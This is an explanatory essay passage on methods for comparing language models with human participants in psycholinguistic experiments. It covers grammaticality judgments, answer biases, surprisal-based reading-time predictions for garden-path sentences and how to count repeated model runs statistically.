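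The objection about pairs would be easy to address, because people can choose between two sentences too. In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) had ChatGPT rate sentences against a reference sentence, rate them on a seven-point scale and pick the more grammatical of two. A study that gave people and models all three tasks could compare their answers on the same task, rather than comparing a ranking with a yes-or-no judgement.

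Whether models and people must do the same task depends on the claim being tested. Typed answers are the right measure for the claim that models give judgments as people do, and both davinci models did badly on them even in Hu and colleagues' own rerun. The results for pairs count strongly against a different claim, that the models had not learned the grammatical distinctions. Insisting on the human task to test that claim risks what Millière and Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias, judging models by human standards without justifying those standards.

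### Why a cutoff fails where pairs succeed

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain the failed cutoff with a simple account of where sentences come from. A speaker has a message in mind and either words it correctly or makes an error. For a sentence with one likely message, their account amounts to this:

log P(sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log P(wording | message)

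In a well-matched pair, both sentences convey the same message, so subtracting one log probability from the other cancels the first term and leaves the difference between correct wording and an error. Among unrelated sentences, the first term varies greatly and can hide the effect of grammar. "He went to the store herself" may well be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write about some man far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. GPT-2 likewise assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because texts rarely mention several moons.

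A test of the account measured how well GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B separate grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences without pairing them. The measure is equivalent to the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation. It never exceeded 0.75, while the models chose correctly in about 80 percent of matched pairs. This gap is smaller than one would expect from the dispute, but the 0.75 came from length-adjusted scores, and unadjusted probabilities did worse.

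Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, asked whether ungrammaticality raises surprisal in a way that other oddities do not. They took 50 ordinary sentences and changed the ending of each in several ways. In a sentence about John craving a glass of cold water, for example, the ending became "water cold" (ungrammatical word order), "cold tears" (odd but possible) or "cold laptops" (senseless). In all eight models, the senseless endings raised surprisal more than the ungrammatical ones did. The odd but possible endings raised it about as much as the ungrammatical ones in seven models, and more in the eighth.

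This is strong evidence that researchers cannot identify the cause of a rise in surprisal from the rise alone. It does not undermine matched pairs, because "cold laptops" changes the message, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues' account predicts that such a change will affect probability. But researchers have to ensure that a pair differs only in grammar, since they cannot confirm this from the surprisal values.

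Researchers can also use the model's internal activity. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect grammaticality from this activity. The classifier outperformed sentence probabilities, whether or not the sentences were compared in pairs, and one trained on English also worked in other languages. This suggests that models hold more information about grammar than their probabilities show. However, the classifier's output is a less natural counterpart to a participant's answer, because the researcher has to teach the classifier which sentences are grammatical.

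### Biases toward a word or a position

Stronger models have narrowed the gap in typed judgments. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) tested GPT-4 on four of their eight phenomena in September 2023. It was right 80 percent of the time, and people were right 76 percent of the time. It accepted 93.5 percent of the grammatical sentences, which implies that it rejected about two thirds of the ungrammatical ones. It was the first model in their studies to beat chance on ungrammatical sentences. It still changed its answers slightly more often than people did (12.5 against 9.6 percent). GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

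Models can still be biased toward one answer word, but it is not always yes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that turning questions into a yes/no format significantly changed the answers of five models in English, German and Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly toward yes and others strongly toward no. It therefore calculates accuracy separately for questions where yes is right and questions where no is right, and reports the lower of the two. By this measure, davinci3's accuracy in the PNAS study would be 16 percent instead of 56.

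If the probabilities of the answer words are available, a researcher can correct for the bias by asking the same question about a neutral input, such as a blank. Suppose the model in the invented example makes "Yes" 5 times as probable as "No" when there is no sentence to judge. "Yes" was 2 times as probable as "No" for "Every child have studied" and 8 times as probable for "Every child has studied". Dividing these ratios by 5 gives 0.4 and 1.6, so the corrected answers are "No" and "Yes", which are both right.

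Asking a model to choose between two sentences avoids the words "yes" and "no" but introduces a bias toward one position. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences labelled A and B, presenting each pair in both orders. Ten models picked the same sentence in both orders for fewer than 5 percent of pairs, which means they nearly always chose the same letter. Random guessing would pick the same sentence for about 50 percent of pairs.

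A base version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters was consistent on only 19 percent of pairs, yet its prompted accuracy was 85 percent when Babarytskyi and colleagues averaged the two orders. For each order, they subtracted the log probability of the wrong letter from that of the right one. Suppose a model favors the letter A by 3 and the correct sentence by 1. The difference is +4 when the correct sentence is A and −2 when it is B. The model would type "A" both times, but the average is +1, which is correct. Averaging cancels a constant preference for one letter, so that preference cannot produce 85 percent by itself. This suggests that the probabilities contain information that the typed answers would not show, although the researchers dismiss the 85 percent as a number that merely looks like competence.

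The researchers compared prompted choices with sentence probabilities for the four models that were consistent on more than 60 percent of pairs. The two measures did not differ reliably in three of these models, and probabilities did slightly better in the fourth. A Ukrainian-adapted model just below the 60 percent cutoff did better with prompts, getting 99 percent correct compared with 89 percent by probability. Hu and Levy's finding that probabilities do better therefore does not hold for every model.

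Even sentence probability can be scored in more than one way. Longer sentences tend to have lower total probabilities, so researchers often divide the log probability by the number of tokens. Ukrainian, for example, has a special form for addressing someone by name, which usually takes slightly more tokens than the ordinary form. Dividing by length raised one Ukrainian-adapted model's accuracy on forms of address from 56 to 95 percent. But across all 19 models, it lowered average accuracy from 77 to 65 percent on phrases borrowed from Russian.

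Letting a model reason before it answers does not always solve the problem either. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that models asked to reason about a pair of sentences typically paraphrase them first, and often lose the grammatical feature that matters.

### Five ways to score a choice

The same problem arises in tasks where people choose among descriptions of what a speaker meant. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored four models in five ways, using the items and human data from *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*. The items cover seven phenomena, including irony, metaphor and indirect requests, and each has two to five options.

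| Method | How it determines the model's choice |
|---|---|
| Free generation | The model writes an answer, and the researchers classify it |
| String scoring | The option with the most probable wording wins |
| Label scoring | The prompt lists all options, and the one with the most probable letter or number wins |
| Rating | The model rates each option from 1 to 5, and the highest average wins |
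| Embedding similarity | The option whose numerical representation is closest to that of the question wins |

No method was best for every model and phenomenon. For davinci2, string scoring, label scoring and free generation each did best on some phenomena. Averaged over the phenomena, label scoring worked best for three of the models, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct did slightly better with free generation. The choice of method appeared to matter more for weaker models. Rating did badly even though Tsvilodub and colleagues reported only the best of several rating scales for each model, so they advise against it.

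Besides adjusting a string's score for length, a researcher can divide an option's probability by the probability it has without the story and the question. This keeps an option from scoring highest just because its wording is common. Preregistering the score prevents a researcher from trying all the possible scores and reporting the most humanlike one, which would exaggerate the model's agreement with people.

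The choice of output sometimes makes little difference. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found the same attraction to popular wrong answers whether it scored the letters or the full text of the options. Reporting two scores takes little extra work and shows readers whether a result depends on which output is scored.

### Coding typed answers

Many experiments need free text because the effect appears in what people write, so the rule for coding responses becomes part of the measure. In the PNAS dispute, a model asked to answer C or N responded "I will be meeting with John and Karen C". Hu and colleagues counted this as a correct C. Leivada and colleagues object that nobody would accept such an answer from a person. The response would pass a rule that looks for a C or N at the end but fail one that requires the letter alone. The reply does not identify the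 model or give the number of such answers, so it is hard to tell how much the rule affected the results.

A program can easily code answers that take only a few forms. Sentence completions are harder. In the priming experiment, a program that labels every target containing "to" as PO would include "The patient showed up to thank her", which describes no transfer. Researchers can test a program by having people code a random sample without knowing the conditions, then calculating Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

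κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a program and a person each code 90 percent of the answers as PO, and they agree on 90 percent of answers. They would agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so κ is only 0.44.

Coding errors that differ between conditions can create a false effect even when overall agreement is good. If a model writes PO targets half the time after both kinds of prime, but the program misses a tenth of them after DO primes, the coded rates will be 50 percent after PO primes and 45 percent after DO primes, a false priming effect of 5 points.

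Refusals and other unusable answers raise a similar problem. People may be limited to pressing C or N, but a model can write anything. An unusable answer does not always mean that the model lacks the knowledge. Klein and Kovacs (2024), in *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, gave two chatbots a vocabulary test. The chatbots sometimes answered with words that were not among the options, but answered the same questions correctly in other sessions.

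Researchers can drop unusable answers, count them as wrong or treat them as a separate category. This choice matters more when more answers are unusable. In Hu and colleagues' rerun, about 4 percent of the davinci models' answers were unusable. If half of the other answers were correct, overall accuracy would be between 48 and 52 percent, whatever the missing answers would have been. When 40 percent are missing, as they were for Vicuna in Cai and colleagues' *bonnet* experiment, a rate of 50 percent among the remaining answers could mean an overall rate anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Researchers should report the share of unusable answers in each condition, because if a model refuses more often in one condition, the usable answers there come from a different selection of items.

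Reading the probabilities of the answer words instead of having the model generate a reply avoids unusable answers, but it can hide the fact that the model would not have answered the question. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "No" 0.01, the score is a clear yes, although the model would have generated something else 97 percent of the time.

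## Can experiments that measure reading time be replicated?

A model's typed answer or its probabilities can stand in for a participant's choice, but the main result of many psycholinguistic experiments is how long people take to read each word. People slow down when a word is hard to fit into the sentence, whereas a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for a hard word as for an easy one. Replications therefore rely on surprisal and a rule for converting it into milliseconds. The predicted differences in reading time usually go in the right direction but are far too small for the most difficult sentences.

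### Timing a reader

Many of these experiments use garden-path sentences, such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm". Readers tend to assume the girl was feeding the lamb until they reach "remained", which does not fit. In the correct reading, somebody fed the lamb to the girl. The control sentence, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm", prevents the mistake. In people, the garden-path effect is how much longer they spend on "remained", or on the words just after it, in the ambiguous sentence than in the control.

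In *self-paced reading*, the sentence first appears as a row of dashes. Each key press reveals one word and hides the one before it, and the time until the next press counts as the word's reading time. People often press the key before they have fully processed a word, so some of the delay it causes shows up on the next word or two, an effect called spillover. The *maze task* reduces spillover by showing two words at each position, only one of which can continue the sentence. Participants must choose the right word to go on, which requires working out how it fits before they see the next.

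### Converting surprisal into milliseconds

Researchers first measure how surprisal relates to reading time in ordinary filler sentences. They fit a regression, which in simplified form is:

reading time = a + b × surprisal + c × log frequency + d × length + e × position in the sentence

The last three terms account for a word's frequency, length and position, which affect reading time regardless of its surprisal. The full regression also includes the preceding words to allow for spillover. The number *b* is the conversion rate from surprisal to reading time, in milliseconds per bit.

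The researchers then use the surprisal of "remained" in each version of the garden-path sentence to predict its reading time, and subtract one predicted time from the other. If *b* is 2 milliseconds per bit and "remained" has 6 more bits of surprisal in the ambiguous version, the predicted slowdown is 12 milliseconds.

This procedure also tests surprisal theory, which in its strongest form holds that surprisal accounts for all of a word's difficulty in context. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) explains that if this is true, the relationship found in the fillers should hold for every other sentence, including garden paths.

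### Predictions thirty times too small

*Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) reports this test with 2,000 English speakers, whose data make up the Syntactic Ambiguity Processing Benchmark. Each person read 92 sentences at their own pace in about 25 minutes and answered a question after each one. Forty of the sentences were fillers from published texts. The other 52 covered 13 conditions, with only four sentences each, because people read a difficult construction faster once they get used to it. Between 220 and 440 people read each item, so the researchers could estimate the effect for single items as well as for whole constructions.

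Three of the constructions were garden paths with the same critical words. The table shows how much longer people took to read the word after "remained", where these effects were largest.

| Ambiguous sentence | What the control adds | Observed slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | "who was" before "fed" | 202 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | A comma after "attacked" | 150 ms |
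| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | "that" after "found" | 64 ms |

The surprisals came from the smallest version of GPT-2 and from a recurrent network trained on Wikipedia. Both models correctly predicted a slowdown for all three constructions. But the predicted slowdown was only about 7 milliseconds for sentences like the one with "fed", roughly a thirtieth of the real effect, and about a tenth of the real effect for sentences like the one with "found". The predictions for the three constructions were also too similar to tell apart, although people had much more trouble with some than with others. Within each construction, surprisal explained at best about half of the explainable variation between items.

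The predicted slowdowns are far too small. For GPT-2, each bit of a word's surprisal added 1.12 milliseconds to the reading time of that word and another 1.12 to that of the next. A predicted slowdown of 202 milliseconds would require "remained" and the word after it to have, together, about 180 more bits of surprisal in the ambiguous sentence. The ambiguity would have to make the two words together about 2¹⁸⁰ times less probable, a difference no sensible language model would produce.

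Predicting the right direction only weakly supports surprisal theory, because nearly every theory of garden paths predicts a slowdown at "remained". The theory's distinctive claim is that a single conversion rate works for all sentences, which predicts how large the slowdown should be. When that prediction is 30 times too small, something other than surprisal must be causing most of the slowdown, at least if the model's probabilities resemble those of readers. A higher conversion rate for difficult sentences would not solve the problem, because a rate high enough for the "fed" sentences would predict about three times the real slowdown for the "found" sentences.

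Huang and colleagues suggest that readers drop unlikely interpretations because their memory is limited, and have to rebuild the right one when they reach "remained". *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to revising beliefs about the sentence's structure. Surprisal does not separate these revisions from other reasons a word may be unexpected.

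Alternatively, the theory may be right and the models' probabilities wrong. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) fine-tuned language models on garden-path sentences to bring the reading times predicted from surprisal closer to human ones. The models then captured the slowdown on garden-path sentences they had not been trained on, and became better at predicting reading times for natural text. One set of probabilities can therefore fit both kinds of sentence. But the models learned these probabilities partly from human reading times, so the result does not show that people acquire similar ones from experience with language. The paper also raises the question of what evidence could refute surprisal theory if researchers can adjust a model until it fits.

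### Reading forward and going back

A slow key press does not show what the reader was doing during the delay. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 368 people as they read the same materials, presented as whole sentences. The researchers derived predictions from 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models of many kinds and sizes. The table gives the average effects at the critical word for the three garden-path constructions.

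| Effect of the ambiguity | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word when the eyes then moved forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often the eyes went back | 92% | 8% |
| Extra time, including rereading, when the eyes went back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal therefore came close to explaining the slowdown when people read on, but not when they went back. The one clear exception among the forward movements was in sentences like the one with "fed", where people spent an extra 33 milliseconds on the following word, three times what GPT-2 predicted.

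Timkey and colleagues also tested whether the straight-line conversion from surprisal to reading time was the problem. They compared critical words in garden-path sentences with filler words that had the same surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits in GPT-2. When readers looked back from the next word, they took an average of 1,840 milliseconds to get past that word in the garden-path sentences and 802 milliseconds in the fillers. A curved relationship between surprisal and reading time could not produce both averages, because the surprisal was the same.

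These results suggest that noticing a mistake and going back to fix it takes readers extra time that surprisal does not account for. However, the researchers sorted the trials by what readers did after the critical word. In some of the trials where people read on, they may never have noticed the problem, so the good fit for that group of trials does not prove that surprisal explains successful recovery from a garden path.

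### Models that predict too well

Using a larger model did not help in the eye-tracking study, where models with more parameters and more training data predicted *smaller* garden-path effects. A similar problem occurs with ordinary text. According to Oh and Linzen, early studies found that models that predicted words more accurately also predicted reading times better, but this relationship has reversed in studies since about 2022, which used more powerful models.

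Oh and Linzen argue that current models predict text better than people do, partly because the models have learned more. A large model is likely to give "Tupelo" a high probability after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers do not know where Presley was born and would find the word unexpected. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Consistent with this explanation, models underestimate human surprise at proper names, and larger models do so more.

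The other reason is that the models keep a nearly perfect record of the text so far, so they can predict a name that last appeared thousands of words earlier. Oh and Linzen suggest that this may also explain why the models predict such small garden-path effects, because a model could keep several possible structures available at once. The eye-tracking study gives some reason to doubt this. It included ten models that represent grammatical structure explicitly, with limits of between one and 1,000 on how many analyses of a sentence they can consider at a time. Their predictions for rereading were too small whatever the limit.

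Oh and Linzen describe the existing evidence as preliminary, because most of it comes from natural texts in which nobody controlled what readers knew or had to remember. They propose measuring how fast people read factual sentences and then asking them whether they already knew the facts. To test memory, they suggest texts in which readers must recall a list or a character's name after varying amounts of intervening text. They also recommend training models on less text and weakening their access to earlier words.

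*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers a different explanation for why weaker models fit better. An *n-gram* is a sequence of *n* words, and counts of such sequences give a simple estimate of how likely a word is after the one or two before it. Michaelov and Levy compared surprisals from three families of language models, saved at many points during training, with reading times from two eye-tracking datasets. The models fit the reading times best when their surprisals were most like those from counts of two- and three-word sequences. In one family, the correlation between similarity to n-gram surprisals and fit to reading times reached .99 for the time people spend on a word before first leaving it.

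The proposed reason is that readers' eyes move on quickly. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word when they first look at it, and must start planning the next eye movement before they have had time to fully combine the latest words with the rest of the sentence. Their predictions at that stage may therefore depend mostly on the last word or two.

Michaelov and Levy limit this account to natural text and do not claim that it explains all effects of context. In one garden-path example, the words "the lamb remained" are the same in the ambiguous sentence and its control, so a model based only on counts of three-word sequences would predict no slowdown at "remained". A model can therefore predict how fast people read a newspaper article very well and still miss a garden-path effect completely.

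### When the human result changes

A model can also seem unlike people because the human result was misleading. *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects* (Maina-Kilaas and Levy, 2026) examines the claim that a garden path, a mistaken first reading of a sentence, becomes harder to abandon the longer a reader has held it. In "Before the recruiters could adapt the policy changed", readers first think the recruiters adapt the policy. Adding "for hiring" after "policy" makes them hold that reading for longer. If they "dig in", the garden-path effect at "changed" should grow.

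Some theories predict this because they assume that an interpretation strengthens over time. Surprisal theory predicts it only if the added words make "changed" less expected. Futrell and colleagues had found a slight effect in the opposite direction in recurrent networks, which seemed to conflict with human results published in 2004. But in the 2004 study, the critical word was always the last word of the sentence, where people also take time to make sense of the whole sentence.

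Maina-Kilaas and Levy ran two new experiments that included sentences continuing after the critical word, as in "changed for a second time". After exclusions, they had 167 people in the maze task and 225 in self-paced reading. They found no reliable digging-in overall in either experiment. In both, the garden-path effect tended to grow with the longer phrase when the critical word ended the sentence, and to shrink when the sentence continued.

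The researchers also computed predictions from 16 language models in five families and analyzed each model as a participant. In the maze task, the predicted garden-path effect was reliably smaller in the longer sentences. In self-paced reading, the predicted times for the critical word barely changed, although the effect in surprisal was again smaller. The models' results therefore matched the direction of the human results in the sentences that continued, which are the better test because they avoid the extra processing at the end of a sentence. None of the human trends was statistically reliable, so people may have no digging-in effect in either direction. The new data still weaken the case for counting the models' behavior as a failure.

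The models still underestimated the garden-path effect. In the maze task, the effect was about 450 milliseconds in people and 155 in the predictions. In self-paced reading, for sentences that continued, it was about 69 milliseconds in people and 13 in the predictions. Surprisal accounted for about a third of the effect in the maze task and a fifth in self-paced reading, so the size of the shortfall depends partly on how researchers measure reading time.

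The maze task also changed how people used punctuation. A comma after "adapt" should prevent the garden path, and so should giving the verb a different object ("adapt their strategies the policy changed"). In the maze, the comma helped people much less than the object did, probably because it appeared on both of the words they had to choose between, so it didn't help them choose. The models predicted similar effects for the comma and the object, and people showed no reliable difference between the two in self-paced reading. A researcher who had used only the maze could have mistaken an effect of the task for a difference between people and models.

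### Asking what the sentence means

Reading times do not show whether people eventually understand a sentence. In Huang and colleagues' study, people were right only 44 percent of the time on questions such as whether the girl fed the lamb. Both people and models can answer comprehension questions, so researchers can also compare their answers, without converting model output into milliseconds.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 language models on seven difficult structures, four of them garden paths. People saw each word for 400 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100 milliseconds, and then had five seconds to answer a question. Each person did two practice trials and only one test trial. The models received the whole sentence, the question and a few solved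 examples that used none of the difficult structures.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for GPT-5, an OpenAI model that can reason before answering. Its reasoning cannot be switched off, so the researchers tested it at low and high effort. The first four rows show results for garden-path sentences.

| Sentence | Question | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
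|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | Did the man hunt the deer? | 13% | 32% | 87% |
| The complex houses married soldiers | Are there complex houses? | 19% | 45% | 81% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off | Did the policeman see the lights? | 30% | 45% | 92% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime | Did the chef hire someone? | 42% | 65% | 94% |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | Can you ignore head injuries? | 28% | 83% | 82% |
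| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat | Who did the student like? | 32% | 98% | 98% |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain | Did the barber climb the mountain? | 37% | 100% | 99% |

People answered 28 percent of the questions correctly on average. Guessing would give about 50 percent on yes/no questions, so they were not simply guessing, although late answers also counted as wrong. At low effort, GPT-5 did much better than people on the last three structures but still got more than half of the garden-path questions wrong. More reasoning removed most of those errors. Reasoning did not help every model, and it lowered the accuracy of some small ones.

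People can answer questions about a garden-path sentence incorrectly for reasons other than the garden path. Amouyal and colleagues also tested an easier version of each sentence, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". For this structure, people answered correctly 19 percent of the time with the easier version and 13 percent with the garden path. Most of the wrong answers therefore had another cause, probably the reasonable guess that a man hunting near a deer is hunting the deer. A model that answers incorrectly may be making the same guess.

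People generally do worse on the difficult version, so comparing the two versions is a better test of whether a model behaves like people. Most of the models also did worse on the difficult version, but some weak models did badly on both and some strong ones did well on both. The order of difficulty of the seven structures also tended to be closer to the human order for larger models. The highest correlation was .93, for OpenAI's o4-mini, but a correlation based on only seven structures is imprecise.

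However, people had to answer from memory because the sentence disappeared before the question appeared, while the models had both in their context. Amouyal and colleagues, like Lappin, attribute the models' advantage on nested sentences to memory, and they suggest that garden paths require discarding a wrong interpretation. The way they presented the sentences probably increased the models' advantage, because it made the task depend more on memory for people but not for models. Low reasoning effort also differs from a time limit, because the model can still use every word of the sentence.

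The fast pace cannot be the only reason for people's errors, because the participants in Huang and colleagues' study set their own pace and still often misunderstood garden-path sentences. But they could not look back at earlier words either. Researchers cannot easily make a model read under the same pressure as a person, so it is simpler to remove the pressure from people. They could test another group with the sentence and question on the screen together and no time limit. This would show how much of the models' advantage comes from seeing the sentence while answering.

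## How many participants is one language model?

Cai and colleagues collected 1,000 responses to every item from each of their two models. In a human study, 1,000 responses to one item would normally come from 1,000 people, who have read different books, grown up with different dialects and understood the instructions slightly differently. All runs of a language model use the same parameters, the numbers it acquired in training. With the same prompt and settings, runs differ only in the random draws that select each word. More runs therefore give a more precise measurement of one model, but they do not add participants.

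### What another run adds

Suppose a model has a 70 percent probability of answering "round" when asked about the invented word *maluma*. The standard error of the observed share of "round" answers is about 4.6 percentage points after 100 runs and 1.4 after 1,000. More runs would tend to bring the share closer to 70 percent, a figure that a researcher with access to the model's probabilities could have looked up at the start. Adding human participants also reduces the standard error, but it makes the researcher more certain about speakers in general, because each participant has learned the language separately.

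Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes separate runs with the same prompt as potentially independent draws from one model's response distribution, which is a weaker kind of independence than people have. Treating 1,000 such runs as 1,000 participants makes the confidence intervals too narrow for any conclusion beyond that model. Within a run of many trials, the answers aren't independent even in this weaker sense, because earlier answers affect later ones.

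Responses to the same item also resemble each other, since some items favor one answer whoever is responding. The *effective sample size* is the number of fully independent responses that would carry as much information about the overall mean:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here *n* is the total number of responses, *m* is the number per item, and *r* is the within-item correlation, the share of the variation in responses that comes from differences between items. If *r* is 0, every response counts as a separate observation. If *r* is 1, all the responses to an item are the same, so each item counts as one observation.

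With 20 items, 1,000 responses to each and a correlation of 0.3 between responses to the same item, the effective sample size is 20,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3), or about 67. The table shows that extra runs add little at that correlation.

| Items | Responses per item | Total responses | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 65 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 67 |
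| 40 | 10 | 400 | 108 |

With 20 items, going from 10 to 1,000 responses per item adds 19,800 responses but raises the effective sample size by only 13. Writing 20 more items and collecting 10 responses to each doubles the original effective sample size.

The same limit applies to human studies, because testing 1,000 people on 20 items still samples only 20 items. But those people also show how speakers vary, which repeated runs of one model do not.

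The formula describes an overall mean, such as the total share of PO completions. When every item appears in both conditions, an item's general preference cancels out of the difference between them, so the relevant variation is in the size of the *effect* from item to item. If the standard deviation of the effect is 10 percentage points across 20 items, the standard error of the average effect cannot fall below 10/√20, or about 2.2 points, however many runs the researcher adds. With 1,000 responses per item in each condition, an analysis that ignored variation between items could give a standard error of 0.5 points.

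### Three results from the 12 experiments

Cai and colleagues analyzed their data with mixed-effects models, which account for differences between items. This greatly affected the result of the experiment on short and long words, where ChatGPT chose the short form 26 percent of the time in predictive contexts and 20 percent in neutral ones. Two groups of 10,000 independent answers with these percentages would give a *z* of about 10. *z* is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 count as significant. The mixed-effects model gave a *z* of 1.64 (p = .101), so the experiment did not count as a replication. The effect probably varied too much between items to support a conclusion about new items.

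A much smaller difference was statistically significant. ChatGPT produced the American word for a definition, such as *apartment*, 93 percent of the time for an American partner and 91 percent for a British one (p = .005). Significance depends on the size of an effect relative to its uncertainty. With about 1,000 responses per item, even a small shift can be significant if it is consistent enough across items.

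The estimated size of this effect is harder to interpret. The mixed-effects model estimated a change of 4.39 in the logarithm of the odds, which means that, for a given definition, the odds of ChatGPT giving the American word were about 81 times as high with the American partner. The overall percentages correspond to odds only 1.3 times as high. Both figures can be correct, because the model estimates the change within each definition, and ChatGPT probably gave the American word almost every time for many definitions. Near 100 percent, a tiny change in percentage is a large change in odds. A rise from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, for example, multiplies the odds by ten.

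The third result comes from the trivia questions that called Snoopy the wrong animal. ChatGPT reported an error in 13 percent of the questions with a closely related wrong word, such as *cat*, and in almost none of the correct questions. For this comparison, the paper reports an estimate of 0.87, a standard error of 0.00 and a *z* of 122,035. Dividing the estimate by *z* gives a standard error of about 0.000007, which is not credible for an experiment with 54 test questions, no matter how many times the model answered them.

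Judging from these numbers, the fitting procedure seems to have failed. The odds of an event that never happens are zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so when a condition has almost no error reports, the program has no stable starting point for estimating a change. Such data usually produce a very large standard error, so a standard error of practically zero suggests that the program stopped without finding a proper solution and then miscalculated the uncertainty.

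A second analysis supports this diagnosis. Cai and colleagues repeated the test without two questions that earlier papers had used as examples. The percentages hardly changed, but the estimate rose from 0.87 to 14.40 (standard error 1.15), which corresponds to an increase in the odds ratio from 2.4 to about 1.8 million.

ChatGPT clearly reported more errors when the questions contained one, despite the failed fit. But the human pattern was a difference between two kinds of wrong word, with more errors reported for *mouse* than for *cat*. ChatGPT's difference was significant with all the questions included (p = .036) but not with the two examples left out (p = .109). The estimate fell only from 1.71 to 1.33, so the second analysis does not show that the effect is absent, but it does make this one of the weakest of ChatGPT's ten successes.

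The comparison between ChatGPT and people on words like *apartment* also has a standard error of 0.00. Its *z* is 8,006, so the conclusion that ChatGPT adjusted to its partner more than people did needs a new analysis. The same comparison for Vicuna has an ordinary standard error.

### Treating runs as repeated measures

The simplest way to handle non-independent responses is to treat the model as one participant who has answered many times. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares a model that answers 40 prompts in a session to a person who reads 40 sentences. Both produce 40 observations from a single source, and analyzing them as 40 participants is an error called *pseudoreplication*. According to Lin, ignoring this dependence can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more.

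A researcher can avoid the error by averaging all the responses to each version of an item before running the test. With 20 items in two conditions, the researcher subtracts one average from the other for each item and tests the 20 differences. Additional runs make each average more stable but leave the number of differences at 20. Averaging would also have avoided the failed fit in the trivia experiment, because an average of zero can be subtracted like any other number.

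Averages hide how much responses vary, so Lin recommends a mixed-effects model, with sessions in place of participants, when that variation matters or when the design crosses sessions with items. Adjusting for session matters when each session contains many trials, since a language model that starts with an odd answer may continue in the same way. When each session contains only one trial, the analysis cannot separate differences between sessions from noise, but it must still adjust for item.

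Lin borrows these methods from research on people and says that they apply to language models only by analogy. Human participants differ from one another in lasting ways, whereas runs of a model differ because of random draws and their effects later in the conversation. The methods can support a conclusion about how one model would respond to new items, but not about how other models would respond, because a single model provides no information about how much models differ.

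### Giving each run a name

Researchers can also try to make the runs differ as people do. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, created 1,000 simulated participants by combining the titles *Mr.* and *Ms.* with 500 surnames. The surnames came from US census data, 100 from each of five racial groups.

One experiment by Aher and colleagues used garden-path sentences such as "While the boy washed the dog that was white and furry barked loudly". The control sentences had a comma after the first verb. Each prompt described a named person, such as Ms. Olson, being asked whether the sentence was grammatical, and ended just before the answer. The researchers compared the probabilities of "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" as the next word, which gave them the result of infinitely many runs for each name without generating any answers.

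In one study, five OpenAI models classified 24 published garden-path sentences and 24 new ones as grammatical or ungrammatical. With the published sentences, the two smallest models tended to classify both the garden-path sentences and their controls as ungrammatical. The next two showed modest differences between garden-path sentences and controls. The most capable model, text-davinci-002, gave every garden-path sentence a higher average probability of being ungrammatical than its control. It also showed the strongest effect with the new sentences.

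The match with people is looser than this suggests, because the human figures measured how often people still misunderstood a sentence after reading it, not whether they considered it ungrammatical. Using 1,000 names also did little to strengthen the result, because it did not make the 24 sentences more representative. Aher and colleagues were therefore right to average over the names and calculate the uncertainty across sentences.

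Better evidence that names matter comes from their simulation of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. Pairs of names that made text-davinci-002 more likely to accept one low offer also made it more likely to accept another, with correlations above .9 for offers of $1 to $4. On average, simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman 60 percent of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man 20 percent of the time.

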